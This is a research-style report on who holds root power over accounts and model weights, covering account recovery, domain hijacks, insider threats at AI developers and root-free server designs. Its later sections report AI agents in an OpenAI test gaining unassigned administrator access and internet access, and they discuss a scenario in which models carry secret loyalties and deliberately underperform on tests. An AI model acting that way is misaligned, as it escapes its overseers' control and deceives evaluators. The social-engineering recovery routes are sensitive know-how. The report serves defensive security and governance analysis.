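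An AI developer has good reason to accept a somewhat higher risk of lockout, because it can recover from a few days without administrators but can't recall stolen weights. This reasoning is weaker if the lockout happens during an attack, because an intruder who is already copying files can continue while the company looks for its second keyholder. The four keyholders should therefore live close enough to the safes to open them at night.

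## Account recovery, email and domain names as routes to root

An account is only as well protected as its weakest recovery path. A recovery path is any procedure that restores control without the normal login. A company can divide an emergency account's login among four people and still lose the account if a caller persuades one support agent to reset the login. AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* lists two common mistakes: thinking only about the ordinary login, and failing to protect the email servers, phone providers and domain settings that recovery depends on.

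Suppose a thief has a 0.1 percent chance each year of getting through an administrator's normal login and a 2 percent chance of talking the help desk into a reset. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.999 × 0.98) ≈ 2.1%

Making the login ten times harder to break reduces this only to 2.01 percent, while halving the help desk's error rate reduces it to 1.1 percent.

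### What each provider accepts as proof

Anyone who can read the email inbox registered to an AWS root user can reset that user's password. If the second login factor is lost, AWS verifies the person by email again and by calling the registered phone number, according to AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM*. Someone who controls both the inbox and the phone number can therefore log in as the management account's root user without the old password or any of its hardware keys.

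AWS describes two ways to turn off the email-and-phone fallback. Its security guidance says that registering a second device turns it off automatically, but AWS tells customers of its European cloud to contact AWS Support. A company that relies on the fallback being off should test that it is.

AWS recommends giving one group access to the root user's email inbox and another group the phone that AWS calls, so that nobody has both. Wharton Computing, which serves the University of Pennsylvania's business school, sends root emails and AWS's calls to the same team. A service control policy reduces the danger by blocking almost everything that root users can do in the accounts concerned, but no such policy can restrict a management account.

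If a customer has lost both the inbox and the phone, AWS Support has to decide whether to restore access. SKCC's *[Account] Changed phone but do not remember Root account MFA*, a reseller's guide, says that customers may have to submit notarized documents for AWS to review.

Google relies more on the domain name. *Recovering administrator access to your account* says that a super admin without a recovery phone or email can reset the password after adding a record to the domain's settings to show that they control the domain. An ordinary user can also ask to become a super admin with the same evidence. Google first contacts the existing administrators, and promotes the user only if those administrators are inactive and don't respond.

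Microsoft sends locked-out customers to its Data Protection Team, which it says can reset an administrator's credentials or help a company claim its tenant. In *Contact number needed* (CCLA Office, 2026), a moderator replying on Microsoft's support forum listed the usual evidence: control of the domain, billing history, the tenant's ID, business registration papers and proof of authority to sign for the company. In *My kingdom for a global admin login* (CIAOPS, 2024), a consultant describes having to show his face and photo identification on camera, after which a second party inside Microsoft had to approve the request. A few hours later, Microsoft reset the password of another Global Administrator account in his tenant.

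| Account | What can restore it | Who else could use that path |
|---|---|---|
| AWS management account's root user | The root email inbox and the registered phone | An email administrator working with whoever answers the phone |
| Google Workspace super admin | A recovery phone or email, or control of the domain | Whoever manages the domain |
| Microsoft Global Administrator | Another top administrator, or the Data Protection Team | Someone with convincing company papers |
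| Employee's account | The company's help desk | Help-desk staff, or a caller who deceives them |
| Domain registration account | An email, or the registrar's support staff | Whoever receives the email or deceives the staff |

### The domain name underneath

Companies register domain names through a registrar, which manages the registration with the registry that runs the ending, such as .com. Anyone who controls the registrar account can change the domain's name servers, which determine where the company's mail is delivered. They can then receive new messages, including password resets, but not the mail already in employees' inboxes. They can also add the records that Google and Microsoft accept as evidence of domain ownership.

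The example company uses one domain for all its email. A thief who controlled the domain's registrar account could reset the password of the AWS management account's root user, but would still need the phone or a second login factor. If the company used Google Workspace as its identity provider, control of the domain might be enough to reset a super admin's password, although Google sometimes asks for more evidence. An audit of root power should include whoever renews the domain, even if that person works in marketing and has no administrator role.

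The registrar account has its own recovery process, which often depends on the same domain. If the registrar sends password resets to an address at the example company, a thief who redirects the company's mail will receive them, along with any warnings from the registrar. This dependence is also a problem when a simple mistake stops the domain from working, because the company then can't receive the email it needs to repair the domain.

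*Suspended AWS account, root email broken because Route 53 domain stopped resolving* describes a customer caught in such a loop. AWS had suspended the account until the customer verified it, and would send the verification link only to the root email address. That address used a domain registered through the same account, and the domain had stopped working after the suspension. AWS wouldn't change the address while the account was suspended. One support agent let the customer send the documents another way, but a second agent deleted them. This is only the customer's side, but AWS's own guidance warns against hosting the root email in the account it protects.

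### Deceived help desks and registrars

In September 2023, intruders attacked two American casino companies. Caesars Entertainment told investors that the intruders had deceived an outside IT support company and copied a loyalty database containing many members' driver's license or Social Security numbers. News reports traced the attack on MGM Resorts to a caller who posed as an employee to the help desk. MGM estimated that the disruption cost it about $100 million in earnings. The criminals who claimed responsibility said they had super administrator rights in MGM's Okta system and Global Administrator rights in its Azure tenant. Their account is weak evidence because they were trying to extort MGM, but it matches the pattern Okta had described about two weeks earlier, when it warned of calls to its customers' help desks.

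Between July 9 and 12, 2024, attackers hijacked Squarespace domains belonging to at least a dozen organizations, mostly cryptocurrency businesses. Some of the domains then sent visitors to sites built to steal their money. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2024), Squarespace had bought about 10 million domain names from Google the year before and was still moving customers over.

The cause is disputed. Researchers at the cryptocurrency companies Metamask and Paradigm thought the most likely explanation was that many customers had never set up their new accounts. An attacker who knew the right email address could then have claimed the account and chosen a password without proving they owned the address. Squarespace said it found no evidence of this. It blamed a flaw in logins through other companies' accounts, and said it had fixed the flaw within hours.

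The researchers and Squarespace also disagreed about Google Workspace. Squarespace had become the reseller for customers who had bought Workspace through Google Domains, and the researchers warned that anyone who got into such a customer's Squarespace account had a back door into Workspace. Squarespace replied that it only managed billing and knew of no Workspace accounts at risk. Either way, a customer who didn't need the reseller's access could remove it.

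The cause of a more recent case is better documented. On April 17, 2026, an attacker posing as a member of the team behind eth.limo, a gateway to websites with names on the Ethereum blockchain, persuaded the domain registrar EasyDNS to hand over the team's account. The attacker waited more than seven hours, then changed the name servers at 2:23 a.m. Automated alerts woke the team, and EasyDNS restored the team's access at 7:49 a.m., almost 13 hours after the deception (timeline from eth.limo, 2026). EasyDNS's chief executive acknowledged the breach and called it the first of its kind in the company's 28 years, according to index.vn's *EasyDNS confirms security failure that enabled social engineering attack on eth.limo domain*.

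DNSSEC, a system that puts digital signatures on a domain's records, limited the damage. MEXC's *How Social Engineering Attack on eth.limo Exposed Crypto’s Domain Security Flaw* (2026) reports that software checking the signatures rejected the attacker's records. The eth.limo team knew of no confirmed harm to users.

### When two people claim to speak for the company

Account recovery also determines who gets the accounts in a dispute within an organization. Ruby Central is a nonprofit that runs RubyGems.org, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language. In September 2025, it removed several long-time maintainers' access to the project's code. *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025) says many people called this a hostile takeover.

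On September 18, Ruby Central told one of them, André Arko, that it was ending his access to the live service. It removed his personal AWS credentials but didn't change the root password, which he and two staff members shared. Ten and a half hours later, someone used the root login to change the password and reduce other users' privileges. Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025) calls this unauthorized. Arko replies in *The RubyGems “security incident”* (2025) that he was the engineer on call, that contradictory messages made him suspect accounts had been hacked, and that he locked the AWS account to protect it.

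Arko left the root email address at Ruby Central's domain, which he says was meant to keep the organization in overall control. On September 30 he told Ruby Central that he still had root access. Its staff then found that their stored password didn't work, but they used AWS's reset procedure to regain the account about an hour after his message. They found no evidence of harm to users' data or packages. AWS's procedure returned the account to the people who could read the email and pass the second login check, regardless of who was right in the dispute. If someone had also changed the root email address, Ruby Central might have needed AWS Support or a court.

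AWS makes the same distinction when an administrator leaves. If the account uses a company email address, the company's email administrator can pass on a password reset, but if it uses a personal address, the company has to ask the former administrator.

Legal documents seem to work best when no active administrator objects. In *Partner lockout of Microsoft 365 tenant* (2025), a customer with about £100 million in annual turnover says that its IT contractor used a Global Administrator account to lock out the entire staff, then demanded payment of disputed invoices. The customer still controlled its domain, but says that Microsoft's Data Protection Team refused to help, citing a policy against intervening in disputes "between global admins." In *Cancel Google Workspace accounts*, a thread on Google's community forum, a customer couldn't get a new administrator because an existing one was active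 but not replying, and was advised to consult lawyers.

Even an undisputed change of control can be hard to prove. The new managers of a South African company complained in *client company management change* that Microsoft's support staff wouldn't give them access, although the change was officially registered and the company's banks had accepted it. These are customers' own accounts of their disputes, so they show how recovery can fail but not how often.

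Slack's *Processing instructions* gives a clearer rule for its messaging service. If someone creates a workspace with a company's email domain, Slack takes instructions about the data only from the company that owns the domain, regardless of who set up or paid for the workspace. This rule settles a dispute between a company and an employee, but not one between two people who each claim to run the company.

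Suppose the example company's board dismisses its chief executive, who insists the vote was invalid. The official company register still lists her, and two of the four super-administrators support her. A provider could receive plausible documents from both sides and refuse to act, which would leave control with whoever had working accounts. AWS's automatic recovery would instead favor the side with the root inbox and phone. A court could settle the dispute, but somebody could copy the model weights long before it ruled.

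Whoever wins the legal dispute can probably get root power in the end, even if all four super-administrators refuse to help, because the providers' contracts are with the company. So can a buyer or a court-appointed liquidator. This protects a company from an administrator who locks it out, as Terry Childs did to San Francisco. It also means employees who refuse an order can delay the company's leaders but can't permanently keep them out.

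### Defences and their cost in availability

Many registrars offer a lock that blocks transfers, but their staff can remove it. In December 2019, thieves deceived support staff at the registrar OpenProvider into moving the domain e-hawk.net to another reseller's account. The thieves could then remove the lock silently and move the domain to a second registrar three days later, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020).

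A registry lock is harder to get around. Namefi's *Domain Hijacking vs DNS Hijacking* explains that the registry itself refuses to change the registration until it has confirmed the request through a separate channel. The company has to lift the lock before every legitimate change, which slows a move to new name servers during an outage. ICANN adds that some registries and registrars don't offer the lock, and that it often costs extra.

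The lock doesn't cover the records on the name servers. A thief who gets into the service that runs those servers can redirect the company's mail without contacting the registry. The lock also depends on the registry's staff. On April 14, 2026, attackers deceived the registry for Finland's .fi domains and took control of the cryptocurrency exchange CoW Swap's domain for several hours, which cost users an estimated $1.2 million, according to index.vn.

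A separate domain for recovery email removes the circular dependency if its registrar account doesn't depend on the main domain. The example company could register one with a different registrar and use it only for root email addresses. An attacker who took over the main domain then wouldn't receive the reset emails. But the company would have to remember to renew a domain that nobody uses from day to day. If it forgot, a stranger could buy the domain and receive the reset emails.

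Hardware keys make the ordinary login much harder to steal, but they don't help if an attacker can replace them through account recovery. Attackers also exploit the setup of new login methods. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys, a kind of login key stored on a device, as a pretext for taking over accounts. Spare keys reduce the need for recovery. AWS allows eight devices per root user, so a company can keep several in different places and, if it is confident it won't lose them all, turn off the email-and-phone fallback.

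After the April attack, eth.limo chose to move to a registrar service with no manual account recovery. Callers can't trick support staff into resetting an account if the staff have no way to do it, but an owner who loses every login could lose the domain too. Slow recovery can also do serious harm, even when it works. *Urgent production down 10 days stuck in root MFA recovery loop* reports that a company's live service had been down for ten days after the company lost touch with the developer who had set up its AWS account.

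One compromise is to require two people to approve a recovery and then wait 24 hours before completing it. The provider would notify several people at addresses outside the affected domain, and any of them could stop the request. At eth.limo, this would probably have exposed the impostor before the name servers changed. An owner who was really locked out would lose a day, which an AI developer can usually tolerate if its other administrator accounts still work. The delay is much more harmful when a thief already controls the account and the real owner is asking for recovery. The company should therefore agree with its registrar in advance on a way to freeze the domain immediately, without giving anyone control until the checks are complete.

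## What AI developers have disclosed about privileged access

Company leaders can usually regain root access eventually, even if their administrators refuse to help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this kind of control at an AI developer could endanger a whole country, because a small group, or even one person, with control of very advanced AI could use it to seize power.

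A coup today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI systems that replaced these people would remove that check if they obeyed a single leader. Much of the argument depends on access inside the developer:

1. The company withholds its strongest models from the public, and perhaps from most employees, because they are dangerous.
2. The chief executive demands unrestricted use of them without monitoring, on the grounds of productivity or legal risk. Employees would find it hard to prevent this.
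3. AI systems take over the research, so fewer people see how the company trains its models.
4. The executive has those systems give the next model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden aim of serving one person. That model passes the loyalty on to its successors and deliberately does badly on tests, so outsiders underestimate it.
5. Governments and armed forces adopt the models, which later act on the executive's orders.

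The last step isn't always necessary. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else might break into military systems directly, or use AI to design and build weapons in secret.

None of this requires the executive to have a super-administrator account, since the second step is only a demand. But an executive who could use one to change the training code, replace the weights and edit the logs would have fewer colleagues to persuade or deceive.

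### Objections and proposed safeguards

Forethought accepts that the argument depends on AI much more capable than the models of April 2025, and that the secret loyalties people could create then were basic and easy to find. However, the third step may be close. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams by early 2027.

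Competition is a stronger objection. If several companies have similar models, each can test the others' products, and no executive has a decisive advantage. The paper accepts that a single dominant developer would be much more dangerous, but it predicts that rising costs and faster AI research will reduce the number of leading companies. The objection's strength depends largely on that forecast and on whether finding a hidden loyalty stays easier than creating one.

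A leader could also remove the safeguards before misusing the models. The paper concedes this too, but argues that removing a useful, well-established safeguard takes effort and gives other powerful people a reason to object. It also predicts that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance.

They want security measures that hold against "even the most senior insiders". For example, a company could:

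- Allow access to models without safety restrictions only through a service that logs every use, or only with several people's permission.
- Divide model development among different teams, and have more than one person review all the code.
- Compute a hash of the weights right after training, store it in several safe places and check regularly that it still matches.
- Have a team of testers try to get unauthorized access and insert a secret loyalty.

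The hash would expose a change made after training, but not a loyalty the model acquired during training, because the hash would be computed from a model that was already disloyal. The company would need the divided teams and the code review to prevent such a loyalty.

Ordinary security advice can conflict with these aims. Restricting a dangerous model to five trusted employees makes it harder to steal, but gives those five a capability that nobody else has. Forethought recommends sharing such models with outside auditors and several parts of government, and having more than one party monitor their use. Sharing a model this way makes sense if the people who can use it can't copy or retrain it.

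### Approvals for access to model weights

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe systems that require approval for access to weights. In a 2024 account of its research systems, OpenAI describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends each request to approvers chosen by written policies. Access to storage that contains model weights needs approval from several people, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. A language model, then GPT-4, suggested narrow roles to employees who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and people checked its suggestions.

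OpenAI also required several people to approve code before it reached the deployment pipeline for its research systems, which made it harder for a single maintainer to bypass AccessManager. But OpenAI allowed exceptions when research needed them, with other controls to compensate, and did not say how many exceptions it allowed.

Because these systems relied on Entra ID and Azure, a Global Administrator could ordinarily have reached the storage without sending a request to AccessManager. OpenAI may have blocked this route, or set an alarm on it, without saying so publicly.

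Anthropic described its own system a year later, when it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says these controls make an attacker who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights.

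Anthropic combined this with limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes a second. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit slows both insiders and outsiders, unless the thief can raise it. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and didn't say who could change the limit.

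The same document lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. The rule for "any employee" therefore described how the system was meant to work, and some access may have been possible outside it.

### The insiders that Anthropic excluded

ASL-3 was meant to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and some insiders. On May 14, 2025, the month it introduced these protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered, in what it called a minor revision. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

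Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anyone else is a basic insider. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the classification is based on access, not skill. At the example company, all six engineers who hold the role for reading weights would be sophisticated insiders, and an expert hacker in the marketing department would be a basic one.

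The second-person rule therefore applies mainly to people whom Anthropic didn't claim its protections as a whole would stop. The rule should still hinder a dishonest engineer, who would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

In the policy, Anthropic explains that it excluded states that target the company, including by recruiting insiders, because it expected further testing to confirm that its model would add little to their ability to do harm. This is reasonable for a government with its own weapons scientists, but it doesn't explain the exclusion of an engineer who steals the weights to sell them to a criminal group. The change left out the people best placed to take the weights, although stopping a trusted person with legitimate access is very hard, and a company is right not to promise more than it can deliver.

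#### Staff at the cloud providers

Readers of the policy have also disagreed about how it treats the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. On one reading, these companies have authorized access to the weights because they control the machines, so their executives count as sophisticated insiders and the standard doesn't cover them. On that reading, the standard wouldn't cover theft even by the chief executive of a cloud company that develops rival models, who could copy Claude's weights from the company's own data center.

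The other reading is based on the policy's list of threats, which refers to "internal employees". If only Anthropic's staff can be insiders, a cloud company's employees who stole the weights would be corporate spies, whom the standard does cover. Anthropic would then have to show that its protections work against people who administer the hardware those protections run on, which would be difficult.

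To address this problem, Anthropic says it requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, audit logs, and approval before anyone deploys a model. These controls reduce the danger from one rogue technician but offer less protection against a decision by the partner's leadership, since the partner runs them. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement that accompanied the technical account, Anthropic promised further work on more sophisticated insider threats but didn't set a date.

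Anthropic is now building its own data centers, and in October 2026 it added their physical security to its public goals. Models that run there will depend less on cloud companies' staff and more on Anthropic's own staff.

### Standing access after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in August 2026 that they were cutting standing privileges, and both had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Neither company described the cuts as simply a response to those break-ins. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), although the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had made the work more urgent. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, before its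 own incidents came to light.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that an approval rule does little to stop an intruder who can gain access without requesting it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, which were supposed to have no internet access. The models could reach Artifactory, a service for installing software packages. In June, AI agents gained administrator access to Artifactory by exploiting a flaw in how it renewed tokens. OpenAI rebuilt the service, but on July 13 agents obtained its signing key and forged administrator credentials.

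By July 19, the agents had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters, although nobody had assigned them a role there, and had reached secrets stored in the cloud. OpenAI found them the same day through a security alert about unusual activity. An internal team had seen agents getting unauthorized internet access as early as late May, but the first security responders in July didn't know how significant this was.

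OpenAI then promised further controls on access to weights, and clearer rules on who can stop a training run or approve restarting it. Clearer rules are useful even without a dishonest insider, because an alarm achieves little if no one is sure who may act on it. OpenAI hasn't said whether an executive can overrule the person who stops a run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but doesn't give the number removed or the number left. In October 2024, Anthropic had planned to use approvals and code review to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. Some standing access remained when the newer effort began, but this doesn't prove that the earlier plan failed, because the 2026 statement covers more systems.

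Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. Preventing accidents is a lower standard than stopping an administrator who turns the protections off on purpose.

### Access to the models without access to the weights

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed a failure that no rule about model weights would have prevented. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

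The route stayed open for several weeks, until someone outside the company tipped Anthropic off in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data.

The Risk Report also disclosed a longer lapse on the same platforms, where the biological filters had been off for contractors' conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, says the lapse lasted eleven months and that Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier. Anthropic revised a previous risk rating as a result.

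Although the contractors held low-level positions and weren't super-administrators, they used a powerful model without its usual restrictions, which is what Forethought warns about. There is no sign that they wanted to seize power. If monitoring missed several weeks of this, it could also miss an executive whose requests look like normal work. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the failure, which outsiders would probably not have discovered in full.

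### Limits that would cover the chief executive

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require rules on internal use, backed by controls or monitoring, that apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. The same wording appeared in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026).

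This appears in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to unilaterally. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the most careless developers could end up in the lead. That argument is reasonable for expensive measures that slow research, but much weaker for limits on a chief executive's own access, which would barely slow research and which a company could adopt whatever its rivals did.

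Anthropic makes a firmer promise to require a strong argument for safety, along the lines of the industry recommendations, if it has or will soon have a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Forethought's scenario would also be most dangerous in that situation, because one company would have capabilities that nobody else had.

Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behavior by employees. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, sets a target date of January 1, 2027. Such records could reveal that an executive ordered an unusual training run. They would be less useful if the executive's subordinates could edit them or decide which findings to ignore.

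An insider could also replace the model doing the searching with one that overlooks one person's activity. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which should help detect a replacement, but it can't show that the approved weights are free of a secret loyalty.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists two other ideas that directly concern insiders. One was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. The other was a trial in which researchers would work with models only through a service, without handling the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic instead selected the output check and a small-scale model of a highly secured research environment, though it may still have adopted either of the first two ideas elsewhere in the company.

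### Who controls the controls

Since whoever runs an approval system may be able to get around it, the table applies three questions to the main disclosures.

| Disclosure | Who administers the approval system? | Who can change its logs? | Does it cover executives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AccessManager, 2024 | Not stated. Policies determine the approvers, but OpenAI doesn't say who writes the policies | Not stated. OpenAI deliberately withholds details of its detection systems | Not stated |
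| Anthropic's second-person rule, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated, though Anthropic describes central logs and automatic alerts | The rule covers "any employee", but ASL-3 makes no promise about insiders who can get access |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated for the planned central records | Yes, as a recommendation to the industry |

The gaps don't show that the controls are missing. A company has good reason not to publish the names of the people who run its approval system, because attackers would target them. Anthropic also removes some details from the public version of its roadmap and gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee it. OpenAI may have an independent log archive that it has never mentioned. The table also omits Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which isn't evidence that their controls are weaker.

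Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed some of their own weaknesses. Anthropic had exceptions to its controls in 2025 and accounts with standing access in 2026. OpenAI's most capable monitoring didn't cover the tests in which its agents escaped.

A company could answer the three questions without helping an attacker much. It could publish how many people have root access to the approval system, whether any of them can delete the system's logs, and whether the chief executive has ever received an exception. Outsiders would still have to trust the answers unless an evaluator working inside the company could check them.

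Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and staff can report violations anonymously. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they don't limit what an executive's account can do.

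### RAND's levels and the draft SL5 standard

RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

- SL1 covers amateurs.
- SL2 covers professional attackers who take easy opportunities.
- SL3 covers organized cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4 covers the routine operations of the most capable states.
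- SL5 covers those states' highest-priority operations.

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 have similar names but come from different scales. SL3 includes insiders, while ASL-3 left out insiders with access to weights, so a reader who assumed the two were equivalent would overestimate what Anthropic had promised. Anthropic's current policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for developers whose models can automate AI research, and lists protection against malicious insiders as a separate requirement.

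A March 2026 draft standard for SL5, the highest security level, calls for dual authorization, also called multi-party authorization, for operations on model weights. This is stricter than requiring a second person to approve an employee's access, because someone who already had access would still need a colleague to authorize each operation.

The draft is less strict about who judges the result. It names the company's own security chief or site security manager as the accreditation authority, who decides whether a facility is fit to operate. That person knows the building and its systems well, while an outsider might need months to learn them. But the security chief normally works for the chief executive, so is easier to pressure than an outsider like the DNS root's crypto officers.

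## Whether any architecture can do without a holder of root power

Measures that limit root power tend to leave somebody who can change the measure. Any Google super admin can switch off multi-party approval, for example, and a committee can amend the rules for the DNS root key. A short argument suggests that this is unavoidable:

1. A working access system must be repairable, so its rules must be changeable.
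2. Some person, group or program can change them.
3. Any limit on that changer is a rule in some system, and that rule has its own changer.
4. The chain of rules and changers is finite.

Someone therefore holds power that no further rule limits.

### Who "someone" is

The "someone" could be one person, a group or an outsider such as a cloud provider, and nothing in the premises settles which.

A set of people is sufficient if together they can change every rule in a system without anyone else's consent. Each of the example company's four super-administrators is sufficient alone for the identity provider. If the software required any two of the four to agree, the smallest sufficient sets would be the six possible pairs. The argument shows that a sufficient set exists, but not that any single person is sufficient.

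Even if every system has somebody who can change it, there may be nobody who can change them all, as in a company with two truly separate identity providers.

### Rules that nobody can change

The clearest counterexample to the first premise is a smart contract. This is a program stored on a blockchain, a record that many independent computers keep in agreement. Its developers can include a key for upgrading it, but if they leave the key out, even they can't change it afterwards.

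Systems without a holder of root power exist, but they can fail permanently. In November 2017, a user of the Ethereum blockchain deleted, apparently by accident, a shared piece of code that hundreds of digital wallets depended on. The wallets held more than 500,000 ether, then worth over $150 million, and nobody had a key that could repair them. A company's access rules would fail much sooner without changes, because people constantly join and leave. The first premise therefore holds in practice for systems that must keep working, but a designer can reject it by accepting that the system may break.

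Even an unchangeable program runs on software that people can change. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and diverted about 3.6 million ether. Nobody could edit the contract, but a month later most of Ethereum's operators installed new software that moved the money to another contract, from which investors could withdraw it. A minority refused and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

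The power to change the rules had moved to whoever could replace the platform. This was an improvement over an upgrade key, because many separate operators had to choose the new software, and everyone could see them do it. They could also decline, and after the 2017 accident a proposal to restore the lost money by a similar change failed to win enough support.

A company that ran a private blockchain on its own machines would gain almost nothing, since its administrators could replace the software on all of them. Write-once cloud storage gives partial protection, since the customer can't change the software that blocks deletions but the provider can.

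### Servers without an administrator's login

Some cloud systems have no administrator login, which challenges the second premise. One is Nitro, the hardware and software underneath the machines that AWS rents out. AWS (2024) describes three main parts: cards that handle storage, networking and overall control; a chip that protects the server's built-in software; and a minimal version of the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among customers.

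An ordinary hypervisor gives its administrators full access to the server. Liguori, an AWS vice president, writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that Nitro has "no equivalent of a 'root' user." According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory, and even the most privileged staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

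This makes rare faults harder for AWS to investigate. Its engineers sometimes can't diagnose a fault on the affected server, so they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware.

The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design at AWS's request in late 2022 and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims (Redford 2023, *Public Report*). This is good evidence about the design, but an architecture review can't show that every server has followed it since.

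One of the claims that NCC Group affirmed is that no employee can deploy code directly onto the servers. Employees can still do it indirectly, because Nitro needs updates like any other software. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes the route:

1. At least one other team member or stakeholder reviews the change, as does an experienced engineer from a special review program.
2. The code goes through automated checks that nobody can bypass.
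3. A pipeline builds the software and signs it with a private key that only the pipeline can use. It logs every signature.
4. A separate deployment system installs the software in waves, and reverses the update if something goes wrong.

The power to change Nitro therefore belongs to the people who can get a change through this process, and to anyone who can alter the process itself. AWS doesn't identify the second group, which an auditor would most want to know about. The example company's pipeline maintainers had root power because they, too, could alter the process for making changes.

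This is still an improvement. A technician has no command for reading a customer's memory. To do so, he would have to get harmful code past two reviewers and the tests, and would leave a record of the signature. The damage may also be limited, since NCC Group compared the impact of a malicious user's compromise to that of a small hardware failure.

AWS has since added mathematical proof. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart and comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. The proof can rule out whole classes of error in the code it covers, but it can't control who may replace that code or ensure that they prove the next version too. Wilson, another AWS vice president, lists contracts alongside hardware and software as ways of enforcing the ban on operator access, and acknowledges that this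 kind of computing "fundamentally requires trust."

Nitro also does little to restrict the customer's own administrators. Someone in the example company's management account can still assume a role in the account that holds the weights, and AWS Support can still decide who regains access to a lost account, because neither action requires logging in to the underlying server.

### Software that outsiders can inspect

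Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, also removes the administrator's login and lets outsiders check which software is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and run only code that Apple has signed.

The check relies on attestation, in which a server's hardware signs hashes of the software the server has loaded. Apple publishes the hashes of every release in a tamper-evident log, and a user's device encrypts its request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

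An Apple employee who wanted to read users' requests would have to get a malicious release signed and listed, and Apple promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of listing it. The employee couldn't easily target one person, because an outside company's relay hides users' network addresses and the system that assigns servers doesn't know whose request it is handling. An attack would therefore have to cover many servers, which makes discovery more likely.

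Root power has moved to Apple's software signers. Apple's June 2026 announcement *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company "retains complete control over PCC software." Apple also writes the phone software that checks the log, so it could presumably change that check too. But Apple would have to use this power through a release that leaves public evidence, although a dishonest release might run for weeks before anyone outside the company could examine it.

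#### What inspection can miss

Outsiders can't examine the whole system. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apple publishes only part of the source code and doesn't offer reproducible builds, which would let others compile the source and get exactly the program that Apple ships.

The published source can therefore mislead readers about what the servers do. It includes a check of the signature on one of the tokens that authorize a request. When Dittmar and colleagues erased that signature, the servers processed the request anyway, so the check appeared to be switched off. This didn't let strangers in, because a request still needed a second, valid token. The team also found that, as Apple had promised, PCC's answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests.

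A more basic limit is that attestation identifies a program without showing how the program behaves. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with a small imitation of PCC. The researchers ran two programs on 27 photographs. Both programs passed the attestation and log checks and returned identical images, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly.

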